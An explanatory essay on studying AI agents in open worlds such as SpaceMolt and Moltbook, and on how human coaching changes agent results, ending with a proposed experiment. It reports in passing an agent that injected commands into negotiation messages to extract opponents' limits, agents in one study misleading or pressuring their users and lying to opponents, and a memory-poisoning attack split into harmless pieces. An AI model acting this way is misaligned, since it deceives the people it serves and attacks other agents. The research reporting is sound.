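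Something like this happened in SpaceMolt, where the developers report that a wave of new bot accounts arrived with only their starting credits and pulled the median down. If the percentages for March and April both refer to credits, the poorer 90% held about 120 million in both months. In April they shared it among some 1,200 more accounts, so their average fell from about 39,000 credits to 28,000. Almost all of the roughly 400 million credits added between the two months went to the richest 10%, so new arrivals don't fully explain the concentration.

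Fleets distort the figure further. Parallax handles all the goods of Brocktree's fleet of 200 agents. If it also stores the fleet's wealth, the statistics show one rich player and 199 poor ones, even though all 200 have the same owner. The developers have not published a count by operator.

Later wealth figures are not directly comparable with these, because on 9 July the developers changed how the public rankings value ships. According to SpaceMolt's release notes, totals will rise as a result. Before the change, a ship's fitted equipment could count as worthless for up to an hour after a server restart, and some rare equipment never counted.

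The developers also noticed that the talkative agents were the rich ones. They wrote that agents on leading models such as Claude, Gemini and Grok formed factions and negotiated, while agents on small models running on people's own computers mined and sold ore without talking. They published no figures for this, and a public game has no reliable way to check which model an agent runs on.

Even if the pattern is real, the interface may be part of the cause. Until 18 February, an agent checking its own status could get a reply of about 12,000 tokens, because the reply included its entire log and every system it had visited. Three such replies would exceed the limit of a model that can read 32,000 tokens at once. That day the developers cut the reply to between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens in the newer version of the MCP interface, and SpaceMolt's release notes list cuts to many other replies on 19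 February. Owners who pay for a leading model may also spend more time on their harness. Somebody would have to run small and large models in the same harness, with the same limit on text, to separate these causes.

### One operator can change the totals

In March, the Kurarin fleet had more than 100 automated miners and traders in the galaxy. Dozens of them blew themselves up in waves at one station. The developers worked out that the fleet's owner was collecting the free equipment that came with each new ship. When the developers closed this loophole, the owner had its accounts kill each other to gain combat experience.

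The fleet then left the game, and the number of recorded events fell by 56% overnight. If its departure explains the whole drop, roughly 3% of the accounts had been producing more than half of the activity. Measurements of how agents in SpaceMolt behaved in March would therefore largely reflect this one operator's software.

The death count is an even clearer case. The developers reported 325 ships lost by 18 February and more than 33,800 deaths by 20 March, an increase of about 1,100 a day. Yet in the following month they described 634 deaths in one day as six times the normal number, which implies a normal number of about 106. At that rate, 33,800 deaths would take more than ten months. The developers may have counted ships lost and deaths differently, or the fleet's mass suicides may have caused many of the deaths. Either way, the total does not measure how dangerous the galaxy was for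 an ordinary player.

The spike of 634 deaths had a similar cause. Accounts with names from myCrystalMiner1 to myTransport6 kept destroying themselves in the same star system, and the developers never learned whether this was a strategy, a test or a broken script.

Fleets are also hard to recognise from outside. According to SpaceMolt's interview with Brocktree, the developers noticed the fleet because this one operator was using roughly half of the server's monthly bandwidth. Brocktree guessed that any other player could name three to five members of the fleet. An observer who knows five of the 200 would mistake the other 195 for independent agents that happen to behave alike.

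### DriftMiner-7 and the five-empire quest

The total presumably also includes purchases by DriftMiner-7, the administrators' own Claude agent, which bought common ores at every major station when nobody else would. The release notes use its name in a sample trade, so it was trading on the exchange by 11 February. The developers have not published how many purchases it made.

Large backstop orders of this kind also distorted the output of the game's own market tool. Until a fix on 19 February, the tool reported to players who had placed such orders that iron ore was "in demand", when the demand came from their own orders. An outsider who charts the order book from those weeks can misread the orders in the same way.

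Station managers were among the buyers who later outbid DriftMiner-7. Their money also came from the administrators, so one form of administrator support had partly replaced another.

The developers also set the agents a puzzle. Each of the five empires had tried and failed to build a machine for mining deep ore. Each had run into a different engineering problem, which another empire's technology could solve. Building the machine took rare refined materials from all five empires, more than a single player could reasonably gather. By 19 February one agent had built it. That agent became the only supplier of dark matter and the third-richest player in the game.

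This agent got the materials without any plan for cooperation. Other agents announced rare finds on the forum and put nearly everything they mined up for sale, even when keeping it might have been wiser. The developers concluded that collaboration had emerged from self-interest, but an agent trying to profit would have had good reason to keep quiet about a rare deposit. The skill file also told agents to post on the forum at least once a session, so some of this openness followed from their instructions.

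The quest also became easier while agents were working on it. On 18 February the developers added 158 new sites, so that every rare ore could be found in more than one place, and made exhausted deposits refill. They did not name the successful agent's model or say how much its owner had helped. The case shows that a player could finish the quest under that week's rules, but the success rate for agents is unknown because nobody counted how many had tried.

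### Strategies that agents could read about

In the 18 February post, the developers say that agents worked out arbitrage, which means buying goods in one place and selling them for more in another. SpaceMolt's guide for traders now explains this step by step. In its example, fuel cells cost 12 credits at a station called Haven and sell for 20 at a remote one, so a starter ship that holds 50 cells makes 400 credits a trip. A later copy of SpaceMolt's skill file directs agents to their guide first.

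The guide's text may be newer than the February post, so it does not disprove the claim about the earliest traders. They may have worked out the idea of trading on price gaps from the prices themselves, or known it from training, since it is common in online games and economics textbooks. From 19 February, agents no longer had to find the gaps themselves, because the developers had rebuilt the market tool as an adviser that listed price gaps between empires for the most skilled traders. An agent that trades on a listed gap is using a feature of the game competently, but it has not discovered anything.

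The rescue services in SpaceMolt have a similar history. Agents that ran out of fuel in remote systems were getting help from strangers, and one faction, End of Line, specialised in rescues. The developers had been trying to encourage this. At first they let a stranded player pay for a rescue mission, but the rescuers usually dropped some fuel overboard and left without collecting the reward. The developers then changed the distress call so that it gave a mission to every player within a few jumps. The players organised the faction themselves, and their willingness to help may well come from the models, which companies train to be helpful, but the game delivered the request and labelled it a mission.

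The rescue figures also changed meaning within a single post. The text says End of Line's numbered rescue requests had reached the 1,500s, while the table lists more than 1,500 rescue operations, although a request is not the same as a completed rescue. Trade figures also differ between posts. The March post gives 1,076 direct trades between players, while the April post reports three in a month and calls this "a start".

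The developers note at the end of each post that Claude wrote it and warn that they could not check every story. The main totals come from the game's server, but the stories come from automated daily summaries, chat and forum posts. Much of the published record is therefore a language model's summary of what other language models wrote about themselves.

### A cult with two authors

The March post describes a quest about an ancient object called the Array. The quest needed 20 players to accept an investigation mission, each at any time, but agents on the forum decided that all 20 had to be present at once. A thread on the subject grew to more than 500 replies, and a faction called the Cult of the Signal built a theology around it. When a nearby station began to run down, probably because so many visitors were using up its supplies, four factions took this as an awakening and brought in parts,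 water and gas. The station's satisfaction rating rose from 0% to 80% in about six hours.

The cult formed before the quest's story appeared, or at about the same time, so it seemed to have anticipated the quest. The developers attribute the similarity to their having written the story with Claude, since the cult's founder was also a Claude agent and both copies of the model had been given similar material about deep space.

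This matters beyond the one cult because Claude wrote most of SpaceMolt's text and many of the game's players run on Claude. When one of these players seems to understand a quest unusually well, it may be completing the text as Claude would have written it. Comparing these players with agents on other models would be useful, but nobody knows which agents those are.

The station repair is stronger evidence than the theology because the server recorded the deliveries and the rating. But it is only one event, and the misreading that started it spread through a forum everyone could read, so the four factions did not reach their belief independently. Six agents had confirmed they would attend the gathering when the developers published the post, and the developers' April update does not mention whether it took place.

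### Eight known models in another game

A run in another game, The Null Epoch, avoids one of SpaceMolt's main problems because the person who ran the agents knew which models they used. That person is a developer at the studio that made the game. According to PulseAugur's *Open-weight LLMs tested as agents in 10-day MMO simulation*, an AI-generated summary of a Reddit post, the developer ran eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download) for ten days and collected 93,000 events.

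Firespawn Studios, a small company, describes The Null Epoch as both an online game and a "living benchmark". Agents gather resources, craft, trade at an auction house, form factions and place bounties on each other. A tick lasts 60 seconds, six times as long as in SpaceMolt, which gives slow models more time to act. The dataset covers ten days, or 14,400 ticks, and has about six or seven events per tick. The studio lists two datasets from the game's "Season 0".

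PulseAugur reports that two small Mistral models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, kept track of their situation and goals surprisingly well, in some respects better than larger models. It also reports that the much larger Qwen3 235B took up arbitrage and grew rich.

These results are leads for further tests, because they come from a single ten-day run in which a lucky early trade could have made any of the models look like a skilled trader. The summary's use of "independently" for Qwen's strategy also needs support, because the studio's description lists manipulating the auction house among the things agents have to do.

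The same caution applies to any treachery in the data. The Null Epoch's *Agent Skill*, the game's skill file, lists predation, deception and betrayal among the "viable strategies" and tells agents that the ethics of the world's human builders are gone. An agent that lies after reading this is doing something the game suggested. Running the same eight models with that paragraph removed would show how much of the behaviour depends on it.

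### Moltbook

Researchers have studied Moltbook more than any other open population of agents. It grew to more than 10,000 agents in two days, according to Fortune (2026), and its size has been in doubt ever since. Platformer reports that the security company Wiz found a Moltbook database open to outsiders, with 1.5 million access keys and 35,000 email addresses, or about 43 keys per address. Agents could register without a link to an owner, so the addresses are not a count of the people involved, but the ratio is consistent with some people registering agents in bulk.

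Anyone who copied an agent's key during the leak could probably have posted as that agent, so a researcher cannot be certain that a post made while the database was open came from the agent named on it. It is also unclear how much people dictated to their own agents.

Studies of the site seem to conflict. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* tracked the content and vocabulary of posts over time and tested whether agents became more like those they interacted with. The site's average content stabilized quickly, but individual agents hardly adapted to each other, and no agent had a lasting influence. *MoltNet* (2026) found that agents respond strongly to social rewards and soon converge on the norms of the community they post in.

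Both can be right because they measured different things. An agent may learn that a certain kind of opening collects votes and keep using it, while its topics and opinions stay the same. *MoltNet* would record this as a response to rewards and a shared norm, but a measure of whether the agent's views had moved towards those of its partners would show almost no change.

Neither result shows why the agents behave this way. Agents that post in the same style may have influenced each other, or they may run on the same model and have read the same instructions for using the site. Agents that never change their views may be stubborn, or their harness may load the same personality file at the start of every session and discard most of the previous conversation. An experiment could separate some of these causes. For example, the site's administrators could test whether rewards change what agents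 write by giving extra votes to randomly chosen posts, then comparing the later posts of agents who received those votes with the later posts of agents who didn't.

Results also depend on the kind of post. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* found that posts related to crypto tokens dominate much of the site. Many accounts promoting tokens in similar words would raise any measure of shared style without having formed a norm in the usual sense. They would also rarely change their views, because they are not taking part in a discussion. Researchers studying how agents converse would have to analyse these posts separately.

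Influence on Moltbook can also be slow and hidden. Platformer quotes Sailesh Mishra and Sean P. Morgan, of the security company Palo Alto, warning that an attacker can split a harmful instruction into harmless-looking pieces. An agent stores them in long-term memory and combines them later. A study that compares each reply only with the post above it would miss the influence of a post the agent read a week earlier.

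By July 2026 the excitement around Moltbook had faded. SpaceMolt's *The Site Got a Console* (2026) announced that the game was dropping most of its lobster jokes because the Moltbook meme "has run its course". This is another site's opinion about a meme, so it is weak evidence of how many agents still post on Moltbook. SpaceMolt has continued, and its release notes list release 1,929 on 29 November.

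### Finding comparisons in an open world

Open worlds contain behaviour that a laboratory would be unlikely to set up. For example, an operator with many agents and an interest in loopholes discovered that it was profitable for a fleet to destroy itself for spare parts. Thousands of agents with different owners, harnesses and aims will try far more strategies than ten agents with one prompt, which is an advantage for discovering what can go wrong.

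Explaining the behaviour is much harder, because the prompts and models are mostly unknown and there is no second galaxy for comparison. A rule change can sometimes partly make up for this. When the developers removed the free equipment, the Kurarin accounts stopped destroying themselves and began killing each other. The link is convincing because the behaviour was unusual and began soon after the rule change. A gradual change, such as a rise in trading over a month with hundreds of releases, can't be tied to a particular cause in this way.

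Administrators could create better comparisons without closing the world. In SpaceMolt, stations' shortage announcements include the exact commands for making a delivery. The developers could leave out the commands at a randomly chosen half of the stations and see whether fewer agents deliver there. With February's 33 managed stations, each group would have 16 or 17. The groups would still affect each other, because an agent drawn to one station is no longer available to another. The developers might instead switch the commands on and off at all stations on randomly chosen days.

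The developers could also publish totals by operator, counting a fleet of 200 agents with one owner once. The dashboard already links most players to a website account, so they could do this without naming anyone. If they also asked owners to state their agents' model and harness, the answers would be incomplete and sometimes false, but researchers could at least check whether the talkative rich agents run on different models from the silent miners.

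## What human direction changes

The question of whether human-coached agents will outperform autonomous ones appears on SpaceMolt's website without an answer. The game's records could hardly provide one, because they omit what owners type to their agents. Even if they included every conversation, coached and uncoached agents would differ in other ways. Owners who give regular advice probably also spend more on the model and the harness, which would make coaching look better than it is. It would look worse than it is if owners stepped in only when their agents were losing money, as some may do.

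### Posting times as a sign of a person

Before comparing the two groups, researchers have to tell them apart. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to do this on Moltbook from the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents have a "heartbeat", a timer that wakes them at intervals, every four hours or more on Moltbook, to read the site and decide whether to post. A person can prompt an agent at any moment. Li therefore took regular posting as a sign of a timer and irregular posting as a sign of a person. The method has four steps:

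1. Take every author with at least five posts, and ignore comments, since an agent may reply as soon as someone mentions it.
2. Measure the gaps between consecutive posts, leaving out gaps of less than a second as duplicates.
3. Divide the standard deviation of the gaps by their average. The result is the coefficient of variation.
4. Count authors below 0.5 as autonomous, authors above 1 as human-influenced, and the rest as unclear.

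For example, gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a coefficient of about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give 1.3.

Li applied this test to the 9,838 agents with enough posts, 18% of the 55,932 in the data. Of these, 15.3% were classified as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, while 29.9% were unclear. The 1,510 agents classified as autonomous were less than 3% of all agents in the data, and the 5,387 classified as human-influenced were less than 10%.

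The method can easily misclassify an autonomous agent as human-influenced. Moltbook went offline after its database leak, for 44 hours according to Li, but the dates and times in the paper (17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February) give about 68 hours. If an agent posts exactly every four hours, five times before the shutdown and five times after, it has eight gaps of 4 hours and one of 68. Its coefficient is then 1.8, so it counts as human-influenced. Even if it posted on schedule for the rest of the two-week study, its coefficient would not fall below 1. Li mentions no correction for this when describing the method.

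An agent may also wake up and decide not to post. If it posts at a randomly chosen fraction p of its heartbeats, its coefficient is about √(1 − p). An agent that posts at half of its heartbeats has a coefficient of about 0.71 and counts as unclear. To count as autonomous, it would have to post at more than three-quarters of them.

Errors in the other direction are also likely, because regular timing is evidence of a timer no matter who chose the words. The median "autonomous" agent posted 11.3 times a day, but a four-hour timer allows only six heartbeats. Many of these accounts must have been on some other schedule, possibly a script that a person wrote to publish advertisements.

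Li's main check on the method uses the shutdown, after which a person had to reconnect every agent with new login details. Among agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, against 36.9% overall. This is weaker evidence that irregular agents had attentive owners than it appears, because any agent that posted both before and after the shutdown has a recorded gap of at least 68 hours, which by itself raises the coefficient. Li also gives two conflicting accounts of the restart, one in which the human-influenced agents returned first and one in which the heartbeat agents resumed before people re-engaged.

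Li also looked for the first posts on six topics that had made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness and a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism. Li could classify the first author for only four of the six, and none of those four was clearly autonomous. But 84.7% of authors on the site were not clearly autonomous either, so four picked at random would include no clearly autonomous one about half the time (0.847⁴ = 0.51).

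Li also takes a topic's large decline after the shutdown as a sign that people had promoted it. But a topic can evidently decline without having been promoted, since the phrase "my human" also became almost four times less common, and Li attributes that phrase to Moltbook's own instructions for agents.

Li's data may also be incomplete. Li says the collection contains every post up to 10 February, 226,938 in total, but *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* counts 371,221 posts on 9 February alone. About 96% of that day's posts were commands for creating or registering crypto tokens, so the shares Li reports may leave out much of this activity. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

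### People posting as agents

The evidence that people could post as agents is firmer, although Li reports it second-hand. Wiz, the company that found the open database, counted about 17,000 human accounts, or one for every 88 registered agents. The news site 404 Media confirmed that outsiders could have posted as any of those agents. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either could be traced to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist.

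Li's best evidence of human control is a set of 131,399 comments that four accounts wrote, nearly all on 5 February. They made up about a third of all comments in the first part of the data. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds. The most likely explanation is a single operator running a script, though the comments varied more than those of ordinary accounts, which Li acknowledges could point to several operators. Li treats mechanical timing here as a sign that a person is in control, but treats it as a sign of autonomy in the test for posts.

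People were probably behind much of Moltbook's most famous content, as Li argues. But the timing data do not reliably show how much, and a coached agent running on a regular timer would appear autonomous.

### Writing the instructions and standing back

Researchers avoid this problem when they know who wrote an agent's instructions and keep people out afterwards. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes an international competition run this way. The 278 entrants wrote prompts for 451 agents, which held 180,098 negotiations with each other. Entrants could practise on the sale of a used lamp. In the final round, the agents bargained over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer, and every agent met every other twice.

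GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warm agents did better overall, mainly because they reached more deals. Among completed deals, though, warm agents earned fewer points and dominant agents earned more. Dominant agents lost much of this advantage because more of their negotiations ended without a deal.

The right instruction therefore depends on how much an agent loses when a negotiation fails. In SpaceMolt, a trader who cannot agree with one buyer can place an offer on the order book and wait for another, so warmth may well matter less there than it did in the competition.

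The prompt with the best combined results told its agent to work through its priorities, its acceptable prices and the other side's likely aims before making an offer, and to keep this analysis secret. The agent reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations. Another agent, Inject+Voss, captured the most value for itself by inserting commands into its messages that made opponents reveal their limits. But it ranked in the bottom 4% for opponents' satisfaction, which ruined its overall ranking. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that many entrants had expected a ruthless agent to do best.

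Vaccaro and colleagues used one model throughout, so the competition shows that prompts matter but can't show whether they matter more than the model. The result for warmth is a correlation, because entrants chose their own style and the better prompt writers may have preferred friendly agents.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) varied the model as well. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The agents then traded the employees' real belongings, including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls, without consulting the employees again. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, each agent had an even chance of running on Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

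The model made a clear difference. People completed about two more deals each with Opus than with Haiku. When the two models sold the same item in different markets, Opus got $3.64 more on average, a large difference given the median price of $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale, and Anthropic concludes that model quality mattered much more. This comparison is uneven because people were assigned a model at random but chose their own bargaining style. Aggressive sellers earned about $6 more per item, but the difference shrank to about $1 after Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. The asking price is itself an instruction, arguably the most important one a seller gives, so this adjustment removes part of the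 effect of people's instructions.

For *Agentic Interactions* (2025), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for buyer and seller agents, then matched the agents with different opponents. Results varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves, and differed according to who had written the instructions. The researchers conclude that who designs an agent matters as much as shared information or code, and often more.

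The two results are compatible because Anthropic tested one trait, aggressiveness, while Imas and colleagues compared people's instructions as a whole. A person may contribute a great deal by setting priorities and limits and giving clear explanations, even if telling the agent to be tough achieves little. How much the model matters also depends on which models a study compares. If the two models were closer in ability than Opus and Haiku, the instructions would account for more of the difference in results.

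The people in Anthropic's market were poor judges of how well their own agents did. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. They also rated the two models' deals as equally fair. So an owner's impression that coaching helped is weak evidence that it did.

### A user who stays involved

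People in these markets gave their instructions and left, whereas a coach stays involved. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared several degrees of user involvement in seven bargaining games, with eight models and 100 runs for each combination. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, simulated the user, and only one side had a user. The agent had the user's preferences in its prompt when no user was present. When one was, the agent could ask questions before and during the game, and the user had to approve the final deal.

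| The user's part | Change in the agent's payout | Runs in which the agent misled or pressured its user |
|---|---|---|
| No user | Baseline | Not possible |
| Replies only with phrases such as "I'll leave it to you" | −0.3% | 8.6% |
| Advises before the game, then passive | +7.0% | 8.8% |
| Advises throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% |

The opening consultation produced about half of the gain in payout, and later advice produced the rest. A user who merely replied added nothing. The effect of advice varied widely between games. It raised payouts by 36% in a simple price negotiation, but made no significant difference in two games where players divide several kinds of goods and can both gain by finding good swaps. The simulated users mainly helped agents hold out for more. Agents with a user made 5.0 offers per game, compared with 2.9 for agents without one.

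Some of the gain may have come from the extra computation rather than from good advice. The payout rose by 9.6% even when GPT-5.6 Terra played both the agent and the user advising it, so that the adviser was no more capable than the agent. The second copy of the model gave the agent more chances to reconsider and could also refuse a bad deal.

Having a user also led to more misconduct. In one run, an agent promised its passive user a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system". Agents sent their opponents false or improper messages in 5.5% of runs with a full user, compared with 2.6% without one. This misconduct did not improve payouts. Its frequency varied widely by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 misled or pressured its user in half of all runs, while GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 1.6%. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, identified these cases, so the exact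 rates depend partly on its judgement.

Real coaches may behave differently from simulated ones. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), which compares people with agents in a game of conquest, found that people closed 83.5% of their negotiations, while the standard agents closed 94%. People also talked to more opponents and preferred simple deals that favoured themselves. A human coach might therefore teach an agent to refuse more often.

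Researchers have also tested the reverse arrangement, in which an AI system helps a human negotiator. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), groups without help scored 0.54 on average. An AI coach raised the score by 0.03, and an AI delegate that negotiated in the person's place raised it by 0.08. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These results give little reason to assume that combining human and machine judgement works better than an agent acting alone.

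### The AI Village with and without visitors

The AI Village has operated both with and without public advice. From April to August 2025, any viewer could write in the agents' group chat. *The AI Village*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with the founder from that period, describes visitors sharing the chat with four agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the AI Village blog, "chaos ensued" as visitors helped agents that were stuck, sent them on random quests and sometimes trolled them.

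The organisers thought these early agents needed the help because they were bad at using computers and deciding what to do next. Once better models could manage alone, the organisers closed the chat to the public to be more confident that a strategy was the agents' own. Staff still step in occasionally, and their messages appear in the chat.

The difference in donations before and after the chat closed is weak evidence that visitors had helped. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* lists about $2,000 raised for charity in the first season, and a later event that brought 23 people to a park. In 2026, with the chat closed, one of the agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026), reported that a new charity drive had raised $115 from three supporters by day 371. The new drive was still going on, the agents ran on different models, and the project had lost its novelty. The models also improved over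 the same period, which would hide any loss from closing the chat.

People could still influence the agents in the AI Village after the chat closed. In November 2025, AI Digest reported that the agents had spent 11 days on a daily puzzle game, mostly fixing technical faults, and had sent more than 120 emails to promote it. Anyone who replied could give the agents ideas. The periods before and after the chat closed therefore differ in the amount of human advice, but neither is a reliable test of agents that receive none.

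### Steering residents in AIvilization

*AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a public simulated society with tens of thousands of agents, built at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the company Bauhinia AI. Its residents need food and rest, study to qualify for jobs, and make goods from fixed recipes. Every sale moves the market price a little. A user creates a resident from a short description, including a personality type, and can later set it long-term goals or give it short commands.

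Suppose a user gives a resident the goal of becoming rich. The software stores the goal in the resident's long-term memory. The planner splits the goal into branches, such as education, production and trade, and picks a task that suits the resident's current energy, money and surroundings. Before the resident acts, a simulator checks the planned steps against the rules of the world and repairs any that would fail.

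Fan and colleagues recorded 484,823 changes in residents' profiles, the written descriptions of who each resident is. Profiles changed more in the short term when users steered residents more often. This is an association, and it results partly from the software's design, which feeds users' instructions into the same memory it uses to update profiles. Users may also give more instructions at eventful times, when a profile would have changed anyway.

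A larger change in a resident's profile also does not mean the resident did better, since it could become a committed trader on its user's advice and lose all its money. Fan and colleagues ran controlled experiments, with 80 agents for each version of the software, but these tested parts of the planning system rather than steering. To measure the value of steering, they would need to choose at random which residents receive it and then compare the wealth, education or health of the two groups.

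### A test of coaching in a SpaceMolt-like game

A good test of SpaceMolt's question would run many copies of a game on the same newly generated map, with one of three conditions in each copy:

- **No coach:** agents receive the game's documentation and a common goal, such as the highest net worth after seven days.
- **One instruction:** each agent also receives an opening message from a human coach.
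- **Regular advice:** each agent receives an opening message and then up to two short messages a day from the same coach.

All agents need the same goal, because otherwise the opening message might help only by telling them what counts as success. Each coach's opening message should go to two agents, one in a copy of the world where coaches give a single instruction and one in a copy where they give regular advice. Any difference between the copies would then come from the later advice rather than a better opening message. Coaches should send only words, since an operator who writes trading scripts is playing part of the game.

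The copies have to be separate because agents in the same world share a market. If coached miners sell a lot of ore at a station, the price falls for everyone, and the uncoached agents look worse even though they played just as well. The administrators would also have to give the station managers the same funds and rules in every copy, and leave them alone during the run.

Every agent should use the same version of the same model, the same harness and the same total number of tokens, including those it uses to read and answer advice. Otherwise coached agents might do better only because the model thinks for longer, as may have happened in Pan and colleagues' games. Their passive user also changed agents' conduct without giving advice. To control for this, the software could send the other two groups a neutral message, such as "Continue playing", whenever the coached agents hear from their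 coaches.

Before the first run, the researchers should publish their main outcome and how they will calculate it. Average net worth per agent would work if they value ships and goods at the same fixed prices in every copy. They could also record ships lost, failed commands, and false statements to the coach, which they can check against the server's action log. Coach satisfaction should not be the main outcome, given how little Anthropic's employees noticed.

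Agents in one copy share its history, so each copy counts as one observation. With 20 copies per condition and ten agents in each, the experiment would need 60 copies and 200 coaches, fewer people than entered the negotiation competition. Suppose that average wealth in identical copies varies with a standard deviation of 10%. The margin of error for the difference between two conditions is then roughly:

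2 × 10% × √(2/20) = 6.3%

With five copies per condition, the figure would be 12.6%, about as large as the whole benefit of a full user in Pan and colleagues' games. The real variation could be much greater than 10%, so the researchers should measure it in a pilot before choosing the number of copies.

The researchers also need to decide which differences are too small to matter. If they set that threshold at 10% and the margin of error is 6.3%, an observed difference above 6.3% would be evidence of a real effect. A difference below 3.7% would be evidence that any effect is too small to matter, because the whole range of plausible values would lie within 10% of zero. A difference between 3.7% and 6.3% would be inconclusive.

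| Result | Answer it would support |
|---|---|
| Regular advice beats one instruction by more than 6.3% | Continued coaching helps |
| One instruction beats no coach by more than 6.3%, and regular advice adds less than 3.7% | A good opening instruction is enough |
| All three conditions are within 3.7% of each other | Coaching makes little difference to wealth in this game |
| Regular advice does worse than no coach by more than 6.3% | Advice gets in the agents' way |

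Any of these answers would apply only to the model, game and group of coaches tested, so the researchers should repeat the test with a stronger model, which may gain less from advice. In Pan and colleagues' games, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 19% from having a user, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5 gained 1.7%, which was not statistically significant.

Comparing separate copies shows whether a population of coached agents grows richer than an uncoached one. An individual owner probably cares more about whether coaching gives an agent an advantage over its rivals. The researchers could test this by adding copies with one coached agent among nine uncoached ones, and comparing that agent with the one in the same starting position in the "no coach" copies. If coached agents do better than their uncoached counterparts, but fully coached populations are no richer than uncoached ones, coaching mainly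 moves money between players.
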